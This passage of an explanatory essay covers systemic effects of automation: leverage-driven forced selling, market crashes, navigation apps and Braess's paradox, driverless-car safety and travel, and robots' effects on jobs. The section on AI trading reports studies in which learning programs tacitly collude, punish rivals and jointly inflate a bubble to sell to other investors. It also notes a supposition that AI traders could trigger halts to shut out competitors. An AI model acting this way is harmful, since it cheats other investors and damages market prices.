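The European Union regulates the trading programs themselves. Since 2018, its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms to test each trading algorithm before using or substantially changing it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Disorderly trading is the combined effect of many traders' orders, but a firm has to test for it in an environment separate from the live market, usually without its competitors' programs. If the firm replays old prices in the test,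 those prices won't react to its orders.

Such tests are more useful against faulty software. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after a botched update reactivated old code that kept sending orders. A proof that the program stopped once it had filled a customer's order could have prevented this. Such a proof would have helped much less in the episodes below, in which the programs mostly did what their owners intended.

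### How a borrowing limit forces sales

Suppose a bank holds assets of 100, financed by 90 of debt and 10 of equity, the part that belongs to its owners. A risk limit caps its assets at ten times its equity. If asset prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99, the debt is still 90 and equity is down to 9. The bank may now hold only 90 of assets, so it sells 9 and repays debt. If only one bank does this, the sale hardly affects prices and the bank's lenders are safer.

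Now suppose every bank holds the same assets and follows the same rule, and prices fall by 0.1% when each bank sells one unit. When each bank makes its first sale of 9 units, prices fall by another 0.9%, which forces the banks to sell again.

| Round | Price fall | Equity left | Each bank must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.90% | 8.19 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 7.59 | 5.37 |
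| 4 | 0.54% | 7.19 | 3.67 |

By the end, prices have fallen by about 4% and each bank's assets have shrunk from 100 to about 65. In general, if a bank with assets $A$ is at its limit of $L$ times equity, a price fall of $r$ forces it to sell $(L-1)rA$. If prices fall by a fraction $m$ for each unit that every bank sells, the next fall is

$$r' = m\,(L-1)\,A\,r.$$

The feedback gain is therefore $m(L-1)A$. It is 0.9 at first and declines as the banks shrink. If banks started with equity of 5 and could hold assets worth twenty times their equity, the gain would begin at 1.9. The same 1% fall would destroy more than nine-tenths of their equity.

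An engineer could prove that a trading program always brings a bank back within its risk limit, provided that prices never fall by 10% before the program can act and that someone always buys at the current price. When the bank exceeds its limit, the program meets this specification by selling, much as a data centre met its specification by leaving the grid. But the assumption that someone always buys at the current price may become false when every other bank is selling too.

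Danielsson and Shin (2002) named this kind of danger in *Endogenous Risk*. Endogenous risk comes from shocks that a system generates or amplifies itself. It arises when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Danielsson and Shin compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway on its opening day in 2000. As the bridge moved, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it move more. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined.

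Danielsson and Shin think that risk managers too often treat a market as a roulette wheel, whose result doesn't depend on the bets, when in a crisis it is closer to poker. A later paper, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), describes risk as a fixed point. Traders act on the risk they expect, their actions change the actual risk, and the expected and actual risk must match. A forecast based on past prices can miss this, because those prices come from a time when traders had different expectations.

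Safety tests can add to the problem. British life insurers once had to show that they would stay solvent if the market fell by another 25%. Danielsson and Shin report that regulators suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and weakened it in 2002 to prevent insurers from selling shares in a falling market.

### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

Portfolio insurance is probably the closest finance has come to using a mathematical safety guarantee at scale. Instead of buying put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, a fund followed a trading rule meant to provide the same protection against large losses.

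Let $\Pi$ be the value of the option and $p$ the share price. The option's "delta", $\Delta = d\Pi/dp$, lies between $-1$ and 0 and moves towards $-1$ as the price falls. An insured fund with $N$ shares keeps $(1+\Delta)N$ of them and holds the rest as cash. If a fall in the price moves delta from $-0.3$ to $-0.5$, a fund that began with a million shares sells 200,000. Danielsson and Shin show that after a small price change from $p$ to $p'$, the imitation is worth

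$$\Pi + \Delta\,(p' - p) \approx \Pi',$$

which is close to the option's new value, $\Pi'$. Repeating the adjustment until the option expires gives the fund its protection.

Portfolio insurance rests on a checkable argument that a loss stays within a stated limit, and the mathematics is correct. But its world model assumes that the fund can trade after every small change in the market, at a price that its own sales do not move. By 1987, portfolio insurers managed about $100 billion, or 3% of the value of the US stock market, and many adjusted their holdings only once a day to save on trading costs.

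Between 14 and 16 October the market fell by about 10%. The programs called for sales of around $12 billion, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, so a large backlog remained when trading opened on Monday, 19 October. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% that day. Trading in many shares broke down, and the funds could not make the trades their protection depended on.

The Brady Commission, which investigated the October 1987 crash for the US president, blamed portfolio insurance and similar techniques for its size and speed. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), the economist Richard Roll compared 23 stock markets and found that the United States had the fifth-smallest fall that month in local currency, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. It is therefore doubtful that portfolio insurance was the main cause worldwide. It could still explain why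 the American market fell so fast, and either way it failed when the investors using it needed protection.

### Quantitative funds, August 2007

From 7 to 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered very large losses. They were supposed to be "market-neutral", buying some shares and betting against others so that a general rise or fall in prices would have little effect. The US market rose on the first two days.

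The funds did not publish their trades, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple version of the funds' strategy in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). The simulated strategy bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. Without borrowing, it lost 6.85% in three days and regained 5.92% on the fourth. With eight times leverage, as they measured it, the three-day loss was about 27%.

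Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then reduced their own holdings to limit risk. The quick recovery supports this account, since price moves caused by bad news about the companies themselves would not have reversed in a day. But the evidence is indirect, and they could not identify the first seller. No fund could have included the others' positions in its risk model, because those positions were secret.

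### The flash crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close and recovered much of the loss within minutes. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, shares were already falling when an investment company began to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

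High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then traded them rapidly with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds.

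A proof that the program's sales never exceeded 9% of recent trading volume would have helped very little. The limit was meant to keep them small relative to the market, but volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb.

The official explanation is disputed. CME, which runs the exchange, replied that the seller accounted for only 1.3% of the day's volume in that contract and made more than half of its sales while prices were recovering. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that they did not start the crash, though their usual trading could still have made it worse. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud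 and spoofing the next year, but that did not settle how much his orders contributed.

### AI programs that learn to trade

In all three episodes, people had written the trading rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated programs that develop their own. The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano used to study sellers' prices. In each round, they were given an asset's true value and chose how much to trade. The simulation also included a market maker, who set the price, and other investors, some of whom traded at random.

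The benchmark formulas in the paper show why traders earn more when they all buy less. Suppose an asset priced at $100 is really worth $110, and each unit bought raises the price by one cent. Two competing traders each buy about 333 units, which raises the price to $106.67 and earns each of them $1,111. If both buy only 250, the price stops at $105 and each earns $1,250. But if one keeps to 250, the other could buy 375 and earn $1,406, leaving the first with $938. Buying less also harms everyone who relies on the price, because $105 is further from the true value than $106.67.

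Dou and colleagues measured collusion as

$$\frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is the programs' average profit, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the profit of a perfect cartel. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and average profits were consistently above the competitive level. There were two reasons for this:

- When there was little random trading, a high price revealed that someone had bought too much. The programs learned to punish this with aggressive trading, much as Calvano's sellers punished price cuts.
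- When there was a lot of random trading, the programs simply learned badly. A program that made a large trade and was unlucky gave that action a low score and stopped trying it. If it was lucky, it kept making large trades until the score became accurate. Large trades therefore ended up with scores that were too low.

A regulator who looks only for threats and punishments would miss the second case. In both cases, the market became less liquid (harder to trade in without moving the price) and prices became less accurate.

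Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. That is a fair point about the law, but other traders lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

Slow learning is a limitation here too. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behavior to stabilize, although Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first.

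A second study by the same team gave the programs the ability to plan ahead and added investors who buy when prices rise. Without communicating, the programs learned to create a bubble together and then sell to those investors (Dou 2026, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*). Goldstein, one of the researchers, concludes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that analysing each algorithm in isolation is not enough. A proof about one program's borrowing or losses would have the same weakness, because the strategy works only when other programs join in.

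Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because being in an experiment doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. But the simulated market is far simpler than a real one, and he acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Coordination also varies with the type of AI. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, cites research in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than large language models, which behaved less predictably.

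Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that AI agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and a loss of liquidity, as reported by Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee's November assessment considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). None of these warnings reports a crash caused by learning programs.

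The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing move together, according to Investment Executive. The FSB told supervisors in later guidance to monitor market correlations, A-Team Insight reports. Yet its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out twelve practices mainly for the boards and managers of individual firms, and a firm could follow all twelve without knowing whether its competitors use the same model.

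### Regulation of the whole system

Danielsson and Shin complained in 2002 that regulators looked at each institution on its own. After the 2008 financial crisis, many countries added rules meant to protect the system as a whole, such as extra capital that banks build up in good times. This extra capital prevents forced sales only if banks may use it in a crisis. In the leverage example, a bank that starts with equity of 12.5 can absorb a price fall of almost 2.8% before the limit forces it to sell. But if the regulator required this extra equity at all times, by limiting assets to eight times equity, a 1% fall would again force a sale, this time of 7.

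There is good evidence from Spain that capital buffers help banks keep lending in a crisis. In *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017), Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues studied a rule that made banks set money aside before 2008. In the crisis that followed, an extra percentage point of buffer increased lending to firms by about nine percentage points. Evidence from the pandemic is less encouraging. Regulators wanted banks to use their buffers in 2020, but the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found signs that banks with little capital above those buffers lent less. Britain's Financial Policy Committee recently kept its adjustable buffer at 2% while warning about AI and leverage, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

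Buffer requirements for banks do not cover other borrowers. In September 2022, falling bond prices forced British pension funds that had invested with borrowed money to sell government bonds, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the forced selling. Gábor Pintér, an economist at the Bank, estimated that this selling accounted for at least half of the fall in prices.

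Trading halts, which US exchanges introduced after 1987, give people time to work out what is happening and find buyers. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that halts can help, but they went badly in China in 2016. A new rule there paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and the small gap between China's two limits may have encouraged this.

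Brunnermeier thinks trading halts have been useful but that AI traders might learn to exploit them, for example by triggering a halt to shut out rivals. He is more worried about a "kill switch" that turns off all AI trading. Programs now supply most of the market's liquidity, so switching them off could leave sellers without buyers and investors with half-completed hedges. A similar problem could arise if a million batteries all switched to their safe backup at once. Brunnermeier proposes keeping a separate venue for slower, human trading, which would make markets less efficient on ordinary days but give people somewhere to trade if the programs failed.

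A third approach is to stress-test many firms together. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same hypothetical market shock and asked what each would do. It found that banks would not provide all the extra loans that other firms expected from them. As in assume-guarantee reasoning, each firm's plan could look sound on its own but relied on assumptions about other firms that needed checking. The exercise revealed the mismatch before a crisis but did not oblige the banks to lend.

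Brunnermeier recommends that stress tests include a scenario with AI traders. Questionnaires would be less useful for this, because a firm may not know how its learning program would trade in unfamiliar market conditions. If firms had to hand over copies of their programs, a regulator could run them against one another in a simulated market.

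## Navigation apps, driverless cars and traffic

Drivers affect one another mainly through delay, rather than through prices as traders do. A navigation app can lengthen every user's journey even when it finds each of them the fastest route. Driverless cars can add to traffic even if they crash far less often per mile than human drivers, because people travel more when they don't have to drive. The delay is not a pecuniary externality, because nobody gains the time that drivers lose.

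### A new road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 people drive from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ cars use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes $2000/100 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

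The city then builds a free road from A to B, so short that crossing it takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives after about 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers use the new road, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the whole journey takes 80. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, which would now take $40 + 45 = 85$ minutes.

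Suppose a navigation app came with a proof that it always recommends the fastest route. Its world model would be a map with the current travel time $\ell_e$ on each road $e$. Its specification would require that, for the recommended route $P$ and every alternative $P'$,

$$\sum_{e \in P} \ell_e \;\le\; \sum_{e \in P'} \ell_e.$$

Standard route-finding algorithms satisfy this requirement. The proof holds both before and after the city builds the road, because even afterwards the recommended route takes 80 minutes and the alternative takes 85. The proof assumes that travel times are fixed, much as the owner of one battery takes the electricity price as given. This is almost exactly right for one car, which adds 0.6 seconds to the travel time on a narrow road, but 2,000 extra cars add 20 minutes.

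Closing the new road would bring back the 65-minute journey. A coordinator who could choose each driver's route would do slightly better by keeping the road open for 500 of them.

| | Through A or B only | Over the new road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new road | 4,000 cars, 65 min | – | 65 min |
| Each driver takes the fastest route | no cars, 85 min | 4,000 cars, 80 min | 80 min |
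| Coordinated | 3,500 cars, 67.5 min | 500 cars, 45 min | 64.7 min |

The coordinated plan is hard to maintain, because any of the 3,500 drivers could save more than 20 minutes by ignoring it.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, studied how much time drivers lose by choosing for themselves. They compared

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total travel time when every driver takes the fastest route}}{\text{lowest possible total travel time}}.$$

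In the example, $\rho$ is $80/64.7$, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it cannot exceed $4/3$ on any network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic. This is a mathematical guarantee about an aggregate effect, and it accounts for how people respond. They could prove it because every driver responds in a simple way, by taking the fastest route.

However, delays on real roads rise much more steeply as the roads fill up, and $\rho$ has no upper limit for delays in general. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes $60x^{10}$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. Everyone chooses the second road and spends 60 minutes on it. If a coordinator moved about a fifth of them to the first road, the average would fall to 17 minutes. Even so, the drivers' total travel time is never more than a perfect coordinator would need for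 twice as many cars. Both results take the number of trips as fixed, so they can't account for people who travel more because a journey has become easier.

### When most drivers use an app

Most early research found that traffic information greatly benefited the drivers who had it when few did, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). In a more recent simulation, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated that users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. Users whom the app sent on a different route saved 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers, most of them at Google, used traffic conditions from the pandemic and expected the emission savings to grow as congestion returned. These estimates cover only the app's users, and other drivers may have gained or lost.

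In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of real trips and routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed an app from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each case ten times. The remaining drivers followed slightly randomised versions of the fastest route, to imitate imperfect knowledge.

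At full adoption in heavy traffic, drivers used 4% to 14% fewer roads than with no app. The effect on emissions, which rise with stop-start driving, depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. In Rome, the best adoption rate was between 20% and 70%, depending on the service, and at high adoption some services produced more emissions than no app, with increases of 9.1% for Bing Maps and 2.2% for Google Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps in Rome sent cars to main roads that were already busy, while those in Milan sent them to main roads that had carried little traffic. TomTom's "eco" routes, which take fuel use into account, followed the same pattern.

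The simulation probably exaggerates the harm at full adoption. It used routes that the apps suggested for typical traffic, so the apps could not react to queues their own users caused. A live service would detect those queues and send some users another way.

That correction can cause a different problem by sending drivers down residential streets. NZ Herald reports that some residential streets in Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta, gained 45,000 cars a day as commuters used apps to look for a way to the motorway. The city responded with signs restricting turns. The apps were not the only cause, because population growth had already overwhelmed the main junctions. Detours may even help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated the Swiss village of Schattdorf and found that rerouting 5% of vehicles every six minutes lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide, while rerouting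 more made no further difference. That result comes from a single run, in a village with several parallel streets.

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to checking such effects in advance. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes a simulator that takes three minutes to model a day of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips and half the drivers rerouting.

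### Apps that coordinate their users

A navigation app with enough users could try to coordinate their routes. Çolak, Lima and González calculated in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that giving even moderate weight to the common good would save a significant amount of time overall. Google has tested a mild version of this on real roads, described by Arora and Kreidieh (2026) in *The power of collaboration*. For six months, it altered the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten US cities. The researchers picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city, and the app steered users away from them only if another route took a similar time. The advice changed for fewer than 2% of the trips they observed.

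The researchers switched the whole city between the altered and the normal system on consecutive days. This design can detect a benefit that reaches every driver, which a comparison between individual users, as in the thermostat trials, cannot.

Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, they rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at peak times. A 0.35% gain takes only about 13 seconds off an hour's drive, but drivers who don't use Google Maps also benefit, and the change required almost no sacrifice. The experiment could not show whether people would drive more once the roads became faster, because people don't change their commuting habits for a single day. Google evaluated its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

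A developer could prove that no recommended route is more than, say, two minutes slower than the fastest, instead of promising the fastest route. This limit would let the app spread out its users without making anyone's trip much longer. It would also rule out the best plan in Braess's example, which makes most drivers travel 22.5 minutes longer than the other 500.

More ambitious coordination exists only in simulation. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) used language models to coordinate simulated cars across New York City's road network. Congestion in the worst areas was markedly lower than when a standard algorithm gave each car its shortest route. The simulated cars followed the system's directions, as a fleet of driverless cars would, but human drivers might not.

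### The safety record of driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, has a *safety case* for its cars, which is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. This is not a mathematical proof of safety, but Waymo also publishes crash rates, so its service is probably the closest thing in wide use to automation with a quantified guarantee.

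Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data. They drove almost a fifth of that distance from April to June, judging by Waymo's figures to March. The rates below are the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
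| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Human crash rates come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. The comparison covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters instead of 82%.

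The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities have little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the gap between the cars and a careful driver would be smaller. The cars have driven too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

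Insurance claims support the main result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent, but claims are a different kind of evidence from police reports.

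The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up about half of Waymo's total. These rates could change as human drivers get used to driverless cars.

### Chauffeurs as a stand-in for driverless cars

Crash rates per mile do not depend on how many miles people choose to travel. Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends* recounts that researchers used to study that choice mostly by surveying people about an imaginary future. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb et al. (2022) studied it more directly by giving households a chauffeur, who could drive the family around or run errands alone, as a driverless car might.

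The first pilot, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, had only 13 participants, all from the San Francisco Bay Area. Each household received 60 free hours of chauffeuring within a week, and the researchers tracked its travel that week and in the weeks before and after. Participants made more trips and travelled further, and the increase was greatest for long trips and evening trips.

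A larger experiment followed in Sacramento in late 2019 and early 2020. Forty-three households had a chauffeur for one or two weeks. They made 25% more trips, and the distance their vehicles travelled rose by 60%. More than half of the extra distance came from journeys with only the chauffeur in the car. The households also walked, cycled and used public transport much less, according to Route Fifty's *Driverless Cars Won’t Be Good for the Environment* (2022).

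The 60% figure is a rough guide at best. The sample was only 43 households, and a family with a free chauffeur for a fortnight may save up errands or take a trip it would not normally take. Over many years the effect could also be larger, because people might move further from work. If a whole city travelled this way, the extra traffic would slow everyone down, which should discourage some of the extra trips, but the sample was too small to show this.

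Cities with driverless taxis do not yet provide a good check. Waymo's mileage totals combine passenger trips with empty ones and do not show how people would otherwise have travelled. The company compares its service to ordinary ride-hailing and cites studies in which shared driverless vehicles greatly reduce total mileage. Neither contradicts the Sacramento result, because those families had the equivalent of a private driverless car. Taxi passengers, by contrast, pay for each trip and can't send the car to collect the shopping for free.

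### Multiplying risk by distance

Total harm is the risk per mile multiplied by the number of miles. Suppose people in a city drive a billion miles a year at the human rate of 3.77. That puts 3,770 vehicles in injury crashes. If driverless cars with Waymo's rate replaced them all and total distance rose by 60%, the number would be

$$1{,}600 \times 0.67 \approx 1{,}070.$$

Injury crashes would fall by 72%, less than the 82% fall per mile because of the extra travel. Distance would have to grow to 5.6 times its old level to cancel out the benefit. Waymo puts the break-even point at an increase of just over 80%, which is too low. A car with 80% less risk has a fifth of the risk left, so distance could grow to five times its old level before the benefit disappeared.

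This calculation assumes that driverless cars replace all human driving. A driverless taxi that carries someone who would have taken the bus adds a little risk to the road and removes almost none. Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million of its miles. If they would have driven only half, the reduction is about 330. Total injury crashes still fall as long as at least 18% of Waymo's miles replace ordinary driving, which seems very likely.

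The rate of 0.67 may also not apply to the extra miles, because long journeys tend to use freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. A better estimate would multiply risk by distance for each type of road and add the results.

The same multiplication gives a much worse result for congestion, because a driverless car takes up about as much road as any other. If delay per mile rises in proportion to traffic, 60% more traffic means 60% more delay on every mile. Occupied cars would travel up to 30% further, so people would spend up to about twice as long in queues ($1.6 \times 1.3 = 2.08$). They might mind less if they could work or sleep on the way. In interviews reported by Route Fifty, drivers of partly automated cars said they were more willing to sit in traffic. More pleasant journeys also remove one reason people stay off busy roads.

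### Charging for delay

A road charge can discourage selfish routes and unnecessary trips. In Braess's coordinated plan, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars, and one more car delays each of them by 0.6 seconds, or 22.5 minutes in total. If each narrow road has a toll that drivers dislike as much as 22.5 minutes of travel, the new route is equivalent to $45 + 45 = 90$ minutes, counting travel time and tolls. Each old route is also equivalent to 90 minutes, with 67.5 minutes of travel and a toll equivalent to 22.5. Nobody has a reason to switch, so drivers keep to the coordinated plan without being ordered to. Roughgarden and Tardos describe the general version, in which drivers who take account of the delay they cause others arrive at the best overall pattern on their own.

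Real charges are much cruder, usually a fee for entering the city centre, but they reduce traffic. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) reports that traffic fell by about 20% during Stockholm's 2006 trial and stayed lower after the charge became permanent. London's charge had a similar effect. A centre fee would not stop an empty car from circling inside the zone to avoid paying for parking, so a city with many private driverless cars would probably need to charge by distance.

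## Jobs in automated warehouses, ports and taxis

Taxi drivers lose income when driverless cars take their passengers, however safe the cars are. Such losses are hard to measure at a single company because many of them occur at its competitors. Suppose two firms each pack 1,000 crates a day with 100 workers. One installs robots, which let each worker pack 14 crates a day instead of 10. It lowers its prices, sells 1,540 crates a day and needs 110 workers. The other firm's sales drop to 560 crates a day, so it keeps only 56 workers. The firm with robots has added ten jobs, but the two firms together have lost 34.

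Robot makers mostly rely on safety standards and tests rather than mathematical proofs. The evidence about jobs still applies well to systems proven safe, because employment depends on which work machines take over. A proof would not reduce the work that machines take over, and it could speed up adoption by persuading cautious buyers, insurers and regulators.

### Robot buyers and their competitors in France

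*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found a similar pattern among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but these tended to be larger firms and employed 20% of the workers. Hours worked at the robot buyers grew by about 10.9% more than at comparable firms. Their value added (sales minus purchased materials and services) grew by about 20% more, and workers' share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points.

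The researchers then worked out how much of each firm's market belonged to competitors with robots. Two firms in the same main industry can differ in this respect because they also sell different amounts in other industries. For every ten percentage points of the market that went over to robots, a firm's hours fell by about 2.5%. Adding up both effects gives the change in industry employment:

$$0.035 \times 0.20 \;-\; 0.250 \times 0.156 \;\approx\; 0.007 - 0.039 \;=\; -0.032.$$

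Employment at firms that bought robots rose by 3.5%, giving larger firms more weight. Multiplied by those firms' share of employment, this gain added 0.7% to industry employment. Competition from them removed 3.9%, which is the loss a firm would suffer if all its competitors bought robots, multiplied by the average share of competitors that did. Overall, industry employment fell by 3.2%.

That figure is fairly uncertain. Other versions of the calculation in the *Online Appendix for “Competing with Robots”* give losses between 1.2% and 4.1%. Growing firms may also be more likely to buy robots, which would make robots seem to help the firms that buy them more than they do. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries. Exporters that bought robots did seem to cut their prices, by 1% to 5.7% depending on the method.

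### Why America lost jobs and Germany mostly moved them

Studies of whole regions can include jobs in other industries. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones, areas in which most people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots in Europe. The European data helped them separate the effects of technical progress from those of purely American events, such as a slump in one industry.

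Each additional robot in a commuting zone reduced employment there by about six jobs. Some of the lost jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. The national loss was smaller, about 3.3 jobs per robot, because people in other places gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. The national figure depends on a model of trade between zones, so it is less certain than the local one.

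Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same approach to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They calculated a district's exposure as

$$\text{exposure}_r = \sum_j \frac{E_{jr}}{E_r}\cdot\frac{\Delta R_j}{E_j},$$

where $E_{jr}/E_r$ is the share of district $r$'s workers who are in industry $j$, and $\Delta R_j/E_j$ is the number of robots that the industry added nationally per worker. If a fifth of a district's workers make cars, and carmakers add 100 robots per thousand workers, the district's exposure from cars alone is 20 robots per thousand workers.

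Each robot was associated with 1.7 fewer factory jobs but about two more jobs elsewhere, mainly in services sold to businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security. The net change was close to zero. The margin of error allows for a small net loss, but not one as large as six jobs per robot.

Germany added more robots per worker than the United States, so the number of machines can't explain the difference. Dauth and colleagues point to labour institutions. Dismissing workers is costly for German employers, and many moved them to new and often better-paid tasks in the same plant. Factory job losses were concentrated in districts with weaker unions. Germany also exports a lot of cars, and the new service jobs appeared mostly where carmakers had installed the robots. When costs fall, a factory that sells worldwide can expand more than one that serves a fixed local market.

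Even in Germany, workers who had to leave their plant or industry often lost earnings and did not easily recover, while those who kept their jobs tended to earn more. Most of the missing factory jobs would otherwise have gone to young people, who do not appear in counts of redundancies because they never held those jobs. Many of them started in services instead, and more of them went to university, so some may be better off in the long run.

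### Warehouse robots and the pace of work

Amazon has deployed more than 750,000 mobile robots. Many carry shelves to workers at fixed stations, so the workers walk less and pick more items. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injuries at 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. After a warehouse adopted robots, severe injuries, which cause a worker to miss days of work, were 40% less frequent, but injuries without missed days were 77% more frequent.

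Total injuries rise if there were at least about half as many minor injuries as severe ones to begin with. With four of each per hundred workers, for example, robots would reduce severe injuries to 2.4 and increase minor ones to 7.1, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. A higher total does not necessarily make the job more dangerous, since most workers would presumably accept a few more strains to avoid a broken leg.

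Work pace probably explains much of the increase in minor injuries. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports productivity gains of up to two to four times from warehouse automation. If a robot halves the risk of strain per item but the worker handles three times as many items an hour, the risk per hour rises by half. SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* also attributes the extra injuries to higher productivity demands and repetitive tasks in peak periods.

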